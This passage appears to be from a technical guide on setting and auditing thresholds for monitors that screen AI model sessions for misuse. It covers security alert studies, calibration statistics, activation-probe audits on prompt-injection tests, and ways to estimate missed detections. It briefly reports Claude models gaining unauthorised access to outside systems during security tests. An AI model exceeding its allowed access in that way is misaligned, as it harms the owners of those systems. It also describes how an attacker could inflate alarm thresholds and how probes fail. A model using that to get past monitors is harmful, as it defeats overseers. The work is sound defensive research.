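| Stolen account, used to scan other machines | 22 | 163,878 |
| Previously unknown software flaw, then scanning | 18 | 124,154 |
| Open port, used to flood other sites with traffic | 12 | 17,946 |
| Database account with no password, then scanning | 1,101 | 17,839 |
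| Insider mining cryptocurrency | 1 | 24,921 |

Two more attacks set off alerts that were missing from the records. The network alerts did not reveal the remaining four. Users noticed two of those, and the centre learned of the rest from other tools or people. The detection rate of 7 in 11 is close to the 70% assumed for the company's monitors, but eleven attacks is a small sample, and it includes only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

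The last three attacks in the table account for all 1,114 true alerts in the later period, and the database attack alone accounts for 1,101. A count of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks a centre catches. A new detector that caught only the database attack would still have detected 99% of the true alerts.

The database attack also shows how long an alert can go unanswered. In November 2021 an intruder got in at 03:42. At 03:44 the intruder downloaded files and the captured machine began scanning others, which triggered the first alert. About 1,100 more followed. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the machine off at 07:11. Yang and colleagues examined two decades of attacks and found that more began outside working hours than during them, but the centre discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 08:00 and 10:00.

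Investigating what happened took much longer, with an average of 53 days and a maximum of 253 for 28 attacks since 2016 with recorded dates. An AI company may wait as long to learn whether a flagged session was harmful, and it can't use that session to check its monitors until then.

### Why people miss rare targets

Even a rested reviewer with time for every case may miss a larger share of harmful sessions when they are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the bell-curve model used earlier for monitors, raising the threshold by 0.95 standard deviations would also increase the miss rate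 from 7% to 30%.

A higher threshold does seem to be the cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. If tiredness were the main cause, that ability should have declined. The average shift in threshold is probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

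The effect also appears in people with security training. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that participants in simulated video surveillance missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours.

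In most laboratory studies of the effect, 2% to 5% of images contain a target, which is still far more than the share of harmful sessions in most of the company's queues. A game in which players look for 78 illegal items provides data on rarer targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players presumably also had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. The common and rare items appeared in the same game, so how rare each kind of item is seems to matter, as well as how rare targets are overall. A reviewer who sees malware every day could still overlook the one session a month about a biological weapon.

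If the company has ten monitors for the same harms followed by a machine reviewer, its staff get 488 alarms a day, of which 9.5, or 2%, are true. Reviewers who missed 7% of the true alarms would recognise 8.8 a day, and reviewers who missed 30% would recognise 6.7. This is only an illustration, since reading a transcript for five minutes is very different from glancing at an image.

Feedback may be the biggest difference between the laboratory and the review queue. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, apparently because people who are repeatedly told that nothing was there come to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI sessions rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. They could even shift the other way, since in some experiments where people sort items into categories without feedback, they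 begin to count milder examples as targets once clear ones become rare. The company's reviewers might then start to report ordinary security questions as attacks.

Researchers have mostly failed to remove the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it works by lowering the searcher's threshold.

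The company could imitate those bursts by adding known harmful sessions to the queue. If 25 of the 500 sessions its staff read each day were planted, the share of harmful ones would rise from 2% to about 7%. Reading the planted sessions would take 5% of the staff's time, and the company could use the number they overlooked to estimate how many real ones they miss. Staff shouldn't be able to recognise the planted sessions, or they will learn to find only those.

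### A correct alarm that nobody acted on

In 2013 attackers put malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' card details. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. The detector raised a high-risk alarm about the malware. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

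Adding a monitor wouldn't have helped, since detection and the first stage of review had both worked. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. This explanation would fit the hospital findings on learned distrust, but it is a guess.

The detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most centres also avoid automatic responses because their tools raise so many false alarms that acting on every one could disrupt the business. Frequent false alarms can therefore do harm even if they never tire or mislead an analyst. They make it too risky to let a detector act alone, so every true alarm has to wait for a person.

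### Reducing the work without hiding attacks

False alarms are still the leading operational burden on security teams, according to the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The safest remedies keep every alert but group related ones into cases and show analysts the most suspicious cases first.

Grouping alerts can save a lot of reading. The Illinois centre's detector combined alerts about scanning, so one alert might cover an attempt to reach 200 machines. When Yang and colleagues undid the grouping, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million, so grouping had cut the number by 71%. But the grouped alerts often left out which machines the attacker had tried to reach. They listed only 18,115 target addresses, compared with 69,356 after the researchers checked the connection records. The centre keeps those records for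 only two years, after which the missing addresses can't be recovered. A centre can avoid this loss by storing the list of machines with each grouped alert. Similarly, an AI company that groups alarms by customer should keep every session and score.

Grouping would also have made the database attack stand out. The average machine on that network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, while the captured one set off 1,100. Someone looking at a list of machines sorted by alert count would probably have noticed it well before seven in the morning.

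Sorting by number of alerts would not have helped find the cryptocurrency case, which set off only one. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a score based on rarity, ranking all types of alert by how often they occurred and giving rarer types more points. Each machine's daily score was the sum of the points for the different types it set off. The three attacks from the later period all had unusually high scores. This is promising, but the evidence is weak because the researchers already knew which machines the attackers had used and did not report how many harmless machines an analyst would have had to check first.

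Rewriting bad rules reduces the number of alerts they produce. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined which features of network rules create unnecessary work. Rules made more work if they looked for an indirect sign of an attack, repeated the same alert without limit, or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that matched very general characteristics also added a lot of work, though many designers believe such rules catch more attacks. When one centre applied the resulting design principles, its workload fell without any loss of coverage.

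Distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones is especially useful for AI monitoring. A monitor that reads only the user's request raises the same alarm whether the model refuses or gives full instructions. If the company also checked the model's answer, it could send human reviewers the sessions in which the model helped and keep the refused ones for a slower search for persistent attackers.

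Many centres do little to improve their rules. In SANS's *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026*, a survey of 307 security practitioners, 59% of teams tracked their false alarm rates but only 14% made reducing them a priority. Respondents traced 66% of false alarms to rules supplied by vendors. Anvilogic, which helped produce the survey, sells software for managing such rules. The 66% figure doesn't show that vendors write worse rules than analysts, because vendors may supply most of the rules in use and those rules may also produce most of the true alarms.

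Retiring a noisy rule is riskier than rewriting it, as the folding tables show. Before removing a monitor, the company could measure its contribution by counting the known attacks that no other monitor catches. If only one of the ten monitors covers biological weapons, it could be the last one to remove even if it is the noisiest.

Some centres exempt machines or accounts that have a good reason to set off alarms. This removes many benign triggers, but attackers often use legitimate accounts. Seven of the eleven attacks in Illinois began with a legitimate account that an intruder had taken over. An exemption should therefore cover only a particular kind of alarm from a particular customer, and it should expire. For example, a security firm that always asks about malware should still set off an alarm if it asks about nerve agents.

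Automatic responses save the most time because nobody has to look at the alert. From 2020 the Illinois centre used a system that blocked the source of certain alerts. It handled 44.9% of all alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At five minutes per alert, each member would have needed 127 hours a day to read their share.

The Illinois system acted only on patterns the centre was highly confident in, yet about 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers, such as scans by security firms that the centre had hired. Blocking a hired scanner does little damage, but an AI company that automatically banned accounts with the same error rate would ban about two innocent customers for every three attackers.

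Machine triage does more than rank alerts but stops short of responding to them automatically. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, two of the 20 participants used machine-learning tools. By 2026, 83% of SANS's respondents used AI tools, but only 42% trusted them with core work such as adjusting detection rules. These figures measure adoption and trust, not how many true alarms the tools dismiss. Yang and colleagues recommend testing with as few as one true alert in 10,000 so that the results are realistic.

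If a model dismissed 95% of the Illinois centre's false alerts and 5% of the true ones, the daily queue would shrink from 13,800 to about 700. Analysts would almost certainly still see the database attack, because the model would have to dismiss roughly 1,100 alerts to hide it. The cryptocurrency attack raised only one alert, so there would be a 5% chance of missing it. If the model moved doubtful alerts to the bottom of the list instead of deleting them, analysts could still search them when a user reported something odd. User reports alerted the centre to two of the attacks that its network alerts had missed.

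## Setting thresholds from harmless traffic

The thresholds in the earlier tables came from bell curves. A company whose staff can review 500 alarms a day has no such curve for its monitors' scores, so it has to use recorded sessions to find the threshold that would produce about 500 alarms a day. These sessions are called the *calibration set*, and the company must keep them out of the monitors' training data.

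The company can set thresholds that limit false alarms using only harmless sessions, and almost any random sample of its traffic will do. Limiting missed detections in the same way would require known harmful sessions, and the company has very few of them.

### How many harmless sessions it takes

If the threshold is set so that 0.05% of the calibration sessions exceed it, the false alarm rate on new traffic has about a 50% chance of being above 0.05%, because the highest scores in a sample are about as likely to be unusually low as unusually high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method with a 5% limit and 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each. Only about half of the thresholds met the limit, and cross-validation did no better.

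Their remedy is to raise the threshold by a margin that depends on the sample size. Sort the scores of $n$ harmless sessions from lowest to highest and use the $k$-th as the threshold. Let $q$ be the unknown score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless sessions exceed. The true false alarm rate $F$ is above $\alpha$ only if the threshold is below $q$, which means that at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fell below $q$. Each score does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so

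$$P(F > \alpha) \le \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}$$

The company picks the smallest $k$ for which this sum is at most $\delta$, the risk it accepts of exceeding the limit. This method works for any distribution of scores, and tied scores only make the threshold stricter.

The most cautious choice is the highest score in the sample, $k=n$, which reduces the sum to $(1-\alpha)^n$. If even that is larger than $\delta$, no score in the sample will do. The smallest usable sample is therefore

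$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, a 5% limit takes 59 harmless sessions. The company's limit of 0.05% takes 5,990, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. (The paper's discussion gives 45 for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90%, but the formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

Statisticians call this approach *Neyman–Pearson classification*, after the lemma described earlier, which also starts from a fixed limit on false alarms. Using the minimum sample lowers the detection rate, because the threshold is then the highest of 5,990 scores, which is usually well above the threshold the company needs. The table shows the effect on one monitor under the same bell curves as before.

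| Harmless sessions in the calibration set | Threshold | Average false alarms a day | Harmful sessions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,990 | highest score | 167 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 39th highest | 390 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | about the 460th highest | about 460 | 3.2 |

With one day's traffic, the company gets nearly all of the 3.3 harmful sessions that a perfectly placed threshold would catch.

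The guarantee assumes that the calibration sessions are independent and come from the same kind of traffic as later sessions. A thousand sessions in which one customer runs the same script provide little more information than one session. A sample from one weekday also misses weekend traffic. A week of traffic, with a cap on sessions per customer, would therefore be a better basis for calibration than the same number of sessions from one afternoon.

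### One threshold for a whole set of monitors

Suppose all ten monitors share the budget of 500 false alarms. The company could split it equally, as the Bonferroni correction does, and calibrate each monitor separately to a false alarm rate of 0.005%. That would take at least 59,914 sessions, and it would leave part of the budget unused whenever two monitors flag the same harmless session.

Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Rank*, describe a way to avoid the waste. Applied to the company's monitors, it works like this:

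1. Record all ten scores for every calibration session. If a monitor reads a session several times, keep its highest reading.
2. Replace each score by its percentile among that monitor's scores on harmless traffic, so that 99.9 means the same for every monitor.
3. Give each session the highest of its ten percentiles.
4. Set one threshold on that number, and convert it back into a score for each monitor.

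A session that triggers four monitors now counts as one false alarm. The recorded sessions already include this overlap, so the method doesn't need an estimate of the correlation. If the monitors' false alarms always coincided, each monitor could use the full 0.05%, ten times its share under an equal split, but if they were independent, each could use barely more than that share.

The gain is moderate at correlations between these extremes. If scores follow the bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8, an equal split would use only about 320 of the 500 allowed false alarms and catch 3.5 of ten harmful sessions. The joint threshold would use all 500 and catch 4.0.

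Timans and colleagues tested the method on prediction intervals, where an error means that a true value falls outside its interval. In one dataset, a model predicted 16 product prices at once, and the target was a 10% chance of at least one error. Without a correction, the actual chance was 50%. Bonferroni cut it to 4%, but its intervals were wider than the target required. The joint method gave 10%, with intervals 29% narrower than Bonferroni's.

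The method is based on a similar procedure that Westfall and Young published in 1993, which takes the maximum of the raw scores. Raw scores work poorly for monitors on different scales, because the monitor with the largest numbers would almost always determine the maximum. Percentiles need plenty of data, however. In simulations with a 5% limit, Timans and colleagues needed roughly 100 calibration cases per test, and a 0.05% limit takes far more. Their guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. To keep the 95% confidence of the previous method, the company can compute the percentiles on one batch of sessions and set the threshold on another.

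The same method works for the other ways of combining monitors. For a rule that needs three votes, the company would use each session's third-highest percentile instead of the highest. For a combined score, it would use the sum. The threshold would then produce about 500 false alarms, whatever the correlation on harmless traffic, so the three-vote rule would no longer produce an unexpected 13,860. Its detection rate would still be lower, and would still depend on how the monitors' misses coincide.

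### Extrapolating beyond the data

A company that launches a new model or monitors a few hundred long agent tasks a day may have only 1,000 independent harmless cases, too few to certify a 0.05% limit. The company can instead get an estimate from *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that helped set the height of Dutch dikes after the 1953 flood.

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, use it to set alarm thresholds automatically. They pick a moderately high score $u$, in practice the 98th percentile, and look only at how far the higher scores exceed it. For most distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\lambda$ and a shape $\gamma$. A positive $\gamma$ means that very high scores are relatively common, and a negative one means that scores have an upper limit.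 If $N_u$ of $n$ scores exceed $u$, the estimated threshold for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ is

$$\tau = u + \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\left(\left(\frac{\alpha n}{N_u}\right)^{-\gamma}-1\right)$$

With 1,000 sessions, the fit uses only 20 scores, so the estimate of $\gamma$ is typically off by about 0.2. If the true $\gamma$ is 0 and the company estimates −0.2 with the right scale, it will get about 1,470 false alarms a day instead of 500. If it estimates +0.2 instead, it will get about 85 and miss more attacks. A lower $u$ would give more scores to fit, but *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) points out that it would also include ordinary scores that don't belong to the tail.

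A worse problem is that the highest scores may come from a different group of users than the other high scores. Suppose one harmless session in a thousand involves a security engineer analysing malware. A sample of 1,000 harmless sessions contains about one of these, while most of the other 19 high scores come from odd phrases in ordinary sessions. A curve fitted to those scores can't predict how the engineers' sessions will score, yet the engineers' sessions will cause most of the false alarms at a 0.05% limit.

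Siffer and colleagues tested their method on network traffic, where a flood of connection requests can indicate an attack. They initialized the detector on 1,000 time windows from one day and ran it on the next day's traffic, with a false-alarm limit of 0.01%. It flagged 86% of the attack traffic and less than 4% of the harmless traffic. The limit applied to 50-millisecond windows, but the 4% refers to individual connections, so the test doesn't show whether the limit held.

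The method updates its threshold as scores arrive, excluding those that raised an alarm. It assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same. A second version subtracts a moving average to follow gradual changes. This is risky for a company under attack, because a slow rise in misuse would move the average too. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still uses the method to set thresholds but multiplies them by a further factor. An extrapolated threshold is reasonable for the first days after a launch, but the company should replace it once it has recorded enough sessions.

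### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao applied order-statistic thresholds to activation monitors in four settings, with limits of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence. One probe recognised high-stakes requests, and another predicted whether a model would refuse a request. In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, the monitor predicted whether an agent that had just read a planted instruction would carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicted whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task.

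Gao counted alarms by request or task. An AgentDojo case was ten attempts at one task, and a false alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. The table shows monitors that combined activations with the visible text.

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | Detection at the 5% limit (actual false alarms) | Detection at the 10% limit (actual false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
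| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The probe mentioned earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases, was a secondary monitor in AgentDojo that averaged activations over the whole prompt. The contrast is partly because its AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while the 38 are whole cases. But even the main monitors caught only one or two of the 38 at the same limit.

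Gao separates three causes of failure, and they call for different remedies.

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 harmless calibration units, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% false-alarm limit or the 29 needed for a 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm, which would have looked perfect in a table that listed only false alarms. Small samples probably also reduced detection on high-stakes requests, where the 5% threshold was the highest of 69 scores and produced false alarms on only 0.7% of harmless requests.

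The refusal monitor had plenty of data but still missed 28% of refusals at the 5% limit. Loosening the threshold by leaving out the safety margin only raised the share of refusals caught by the activation probe alone from 72% to 75%. Some refusals score no higher than ordinary requests, so catching them requires a better monitor rather than more calibration data.

A threshold may not hold when the traffic changes. In AgentDojo, the 10% threshold should have given at most 8.9% false alarms at 95% confidence, but the activation probe gave 18.7% and the combined monitor 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms from the probe would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, which was evidently enough to raise the false alarm rate. False alarms were also uneven across cases. At the 5% limit, a monitor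 that read only text flagged 14% of harmless cases involving the messaging program Slack, but under 3% of harmless cases overall.

Adding activations to a text monitor raised detection at the 5% false alarm limit from 38% to 64% on high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% on refusals, but it didn't help in AgentDojo. Gao also retrained the refusal probe to do well at false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. This is only a hint that training for AUROC can be a mistake, because detection at the 5% limit dropped to 57% and Gao had already seen the test results.

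The audit doesn't establish how often activation monitors fail in general. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack and had 38 harmful cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The results also depend heavily on the ten-attempt unit. At the 5% false-alarm limit, the text monitor's detection rate rose from 5% to 36% of harmful cases when only the first attempt counted. Gao had already seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal tests, and didn't measure reviewers' time or test attackers who adapt. Still, a 5% limit is 100 times looser than the company's, and none of the four monitors met Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both limits.

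### Harmful sessions in the calibration set

The company's calibration set contains some harmful sessions that nobody has labelled, about ten per day of traffic. If these score high, they take up places at the top of the list and push the threshold up, which leads to fewer false alarms than planned and more misses.

With ten harmful sessions and a threshold at about the 460th highest score, the effect is negligible. It grows when harm is more common or the limit is stricter. If 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful, a single monitor calibrated on the unlabelled traffic would produce about 240 false alarms a day instead of 500, and its detection rate would drop from 33% to 26%. The effect is also larger for a good monitor than for a poor one. If a combined score ranked the ten harmful sessions above everything else, a limit of ten alarms in a million would put the threshold at the top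 of those ten or just below them.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the loss on nine datasets and compared ways to repair it. In the image tests, the detector was meant to flag unfamiliar kinds of picture. When such pictures made up a hidden 3% of the calibration set and the false alarm limit was 1%, the actual rate was 0.5%.

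| Calibration set | Actual false alarm rate | Detection, compared with no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | – |
| Delete the top 3% of scores | 2.7% | +179% |
| Label the top 50 scores and delete only the true outliers | 1.0% | +52% |
| Perfectly clean | 1.0% | +55% |

Deleting every suspicious score is a mistake because it also removes the harmless cases that cause false alarms. This sets the threshold too low, so detection appears to improve only because the false-alarm rate exceeds its limit. Labelling 50 random cases and keeping only the clean ones was useless here because 50 cases are too few for a 1% limit.

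The company can clean its calibration set without extra reading, because its staff already read the highest-scoring sessions. It should delete the ones they confirm as harmful and keep all the others, including the embarrassing ones. The proof by Bashari and colleagues covers up to $\alpha(n+1)$ labels. For a million sessions and a 0.05% limit, that is 500, which is as many as the staff can read in a day. The method can't remove harmful sessions with low scores, which are the attacks the monitor misses, but these are so rare here that they barely affect the threshold.

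### When the model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one model, and companies change their models often. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and ran the old probes on the new activations.

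*Quantization*, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information degraded most, probably in part because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled such information.

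AUROC again understates the harm. Across all the updates, the median AUROC of the probes for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but their detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of ten percentage points. The ten-point figure is rough because each test had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false alarm rate depends on only one or two of them. Duan held the false alarm rate fixed, so the loss would remain even if a company reset its threshold after the update.

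The damage was usually repairable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the models still contained the information in a different form. An easier repair needs no labels. The company runs the same texts through the old and new models, learns a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and gives the old probe the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired once it had regained half of the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC of 0.70. Duan tested only updates that kept the model's architecture. A company that replaces its model with a new generation will probably have to train new probes.

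### When to recalibrate

The company should set new thresholds whenever it changes the model's weights, a monitor or the instructions the model receives, and whenever a new feature brings in a different kind of session. Before releasing an updated model, the company can calibrate the thresholds on recorded sessions run through that model, then recalibrate on real traffic after release.

Between such changes, the number of alarms is a good indicator of a shift in the false alarm rate, because nearly all alarms are false. At 460 a day, the company expects about 19 an hour. If the false alarm rate doubled, it would see about 38, which would hardly ever happen by chance if alarms were independent. But one customer can set off dozens, so the company should also count how many customers set off alarms. It should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. Separate counts for each monitor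 and type of customer would also reveal a problem like the one with Slack, which can go unnoticed in an overall rate.

The company should not recalibrate a threshold automatically whenever the alarm count rises. A threshold set to always yield 500 alarms would rise during a wave of attacks, when the company most needs it to stay the same. An attacker could also send hundreds of harmless sessions that score high, wait for the threshold to rise, and then attack. Someone should therefore read a sample of the new alarms before anyone raises a threshold. The cap on sessions per customer also limits how much one attacker can raise it.

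A drop in alarms deserves the same attention, because it may mean either that sessions contain less suspicious activity or that an update has stopped a probe from detecting harm. If the company then lowers the threshold until it gets 500 alarms again, the alarm count will look normal even if the probe now ranks sessions almost at random. The company can detect this failure only with sessions it knows are harmful, so it should run a fixed set of them through the monitors after each update and before it sets a new threshold.

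## Estimating missed detections from few true cases

Harmless traffic is enough to set a limit on false alarms, but it can't show how many harmful sessions the monitors miss. The missed sessions are stored unlabelled among hundreds of thousands of others that raised no alarm. To estimate their number, the company with a million sessions a day can use the few real cases it knows about, search its unflagged traffic, or create its own attacks.

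### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the company has ten sessions that it knows to be harmful, and a monitor catches all ten. If the monitor's true detection rate is $d$ and the sessions are independent, it catches all $n$ of them with probability $d^n$. A monitor with a rate of 70% would get a perfect score on ten sessions only 2.8% of the time, so the company can rule that rate out at 95% confidence. It can't rule out 75%, which would give a perfect score 5.6% of the time. The lowest rate that it can't rule out is

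$$d_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

or 74.1% for ten sessions. If the monitor catches only $k$ of the $n$ sessions, $d_{\min}$ is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of catching $k$ or more:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,d_{\min}^{\,j}\,(1-d_{\min})^{n-j} = 0.05$$

| Known harmful sessions | Caught | Detection rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 74.1% |
| 30 | 30 | 90.5% |
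| 59 | 59 | 95.0% |
| 299 | 299 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 7 | 39% |
| 30 | 21 | 53% |
| 100 | 70 | 62% |

These bounds are exact, but they are wide when there are few cases. Network alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre detected seven of eleven known attacks, which supports only the claim that the detection rate is above 35%.

The bounds also assume that the known cases are independent and resemble the ones the company will face. Ten rewordings of one attack provide little more evidence than a single case. If thirty attacks are spread evenly over ten kinds of harm, each kind has only three, and catching all three gives a lower bound of only 37% on the detection rate for that kind.

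### Cases that the monitors found themselves

Most of the harmful sessions a company knows about are ones that a monitor flagged. The set of monitors has a detection rate of 100% on those sessions, however many others it misses. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, because doctors usually verify a diagnosis only in patients who test positive.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, and biopsies of 75 of them find 50 cancers. The other 400 have normal scans, and biopsies of 40 of them find five cancers. Among people who have biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. This rate is too high because three quarters of the people with abnormal scans have a biopsy, compared with a tenth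 of the others. Scaling both groups up to full size gives about 67 cancers detected and 50 missed, for a detection rate of about 57%.

This correction is right on average but very unstable when the biopsies find few missed cancers. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 77%. It would be 87% with one and 100% with none. A published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected rate of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

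The company would have the same problem if it tested one monitor only on cases which that monitor or a second one had found. Suppose each monitor catches seven of the ten harmful sessions a day, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Together they catch about 8.5. If the company counted only those 8.5, the first monitor would appear to catch 83% of harmful sessions instead of 70%, and the pair would appear to catch all of them.

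### Auditing unflagged traffic

The company can look for misses by reading a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. Wei, Zufall and Jia recommend a version of this for social media platforms, which must report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation under a European Union law. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), they built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It was right about nearly 95% of the comments, mainly because 94% of them were harmless, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

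To estimate that 33% without labelling everything, a platform needs to know how many toxic comments the filter let through, which was 4.1% of the comments that remained. By the usual formula, an auditor would need to read about 2,250 random comments to estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, and would find about 90 toxic ones. The precision depends mostly on how many toxic comments the auditor finds rather than how many comments they read.

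The company would also need to find about 90 to 100 misses, but misses are far rarer. A monitor that catches 70% of harmful sessions misses three harmful sessions in every million sessions overall, so the audit would have to cover about 32 million sessions, or all of a month's traffic.

A more realistic audit might cover 5% of a day's traffic, or 50,000 sessions. Even if the monitors had missed all ten harmful sessions, the sample would contain an average of 0.5 of them and have a 60% chance of containing none. If auditors find nothing harmful in $n$ sessions, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about $3/n$, because $-\log 0.05 \approx 3$. For 50,000 sessions, the bound is 6 in 100,000, or six times the base rate. A clean one-day audit therefore can't rule out that the monitors miss every harmful session.

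If the audit found no harmful sessions for six days in a row, or 300,000 sessions, that would rule out the possibility that the monitors miss everything. Showing that no more than one harmful session a day gets through would take 60 such days. People can't read this many sessions, since 50,000 a day at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours a day. If a language model reads them instead, the audit finds only the harm that the model recognises.

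A developer can search every transcript instead of a sample if the first stage takes little enough compute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and uncovered three incidents. Anthropic later discovered that it had left out some relevant transcripts, and a scan of those revealed a fourth. It then ran a simple scan over 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

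That result is reassuring but weaker than the number of transcripts suggests. Finding four known incidents out of four supports only a detection rate above 47%. The simple scan also looked for signs of internet access, which all four incidents involved, so it may have been less likely to find other kinds of incident. The first scan missed the fourth incident because it did not include that transcript. A test of how well a monitor classifies the transcripts it receives would not reveal that kind of miss.

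### Reading more near the threshold

A random audit spends most of its effort on sessions with almost no chance of being harmful. The company can instead read a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Divide the unflagged sessions into bands by score. If the company reads $n_h$ of the $N_h$ sessions in band $h$ and finds $x_h$ harmful ones, its estimate of the total number missed is

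$$\hat{M} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,x_h$$

A harmful session from a band in which the company read one session in 30 therefore counts as 30.

Under the bell curves used earlier, one monitor with a 1% false alarm rate misses three harmful sessions a day. About 2.4 of them are in an upper band of 90,000 sessions just below the threshold, and 0.6 are in a lower band of the remaining 900,000. If the company sampled 50,000 sessions at random each day, it would find a missed one about once a week. If it took 20,000 from the upper band and 30,000 from the lower one, it would find one about every other day, and its estimate would be as precise as one from a random sample twice as large. Wei and colleagues got a similar result on the news comments, where the best choice of bands saved up to half of the labelling.

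The company should still read many sessions from the lower band, because each harmful one found there has so much weight that finding one more or one fewer by chance would change the estimate a lot. The best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of a session's chance of being harmful. If one session is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another, the company should be ten times as likely to read it.

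In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to image classifiers for 1,000 categories, using a collection of more than a million images. After every batch of labels, they updated their estimates of each image's chance of belonging to a category. With fewer than 100 labels per category, they typically estimated a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, to within about 0.1. Labelling only the highest-scoring images worked worse because it skipped missed cases with lower scores. However, each category made up about one image in 1,000, which is around 100 times the rate of harmful sessions in the company's traffic.

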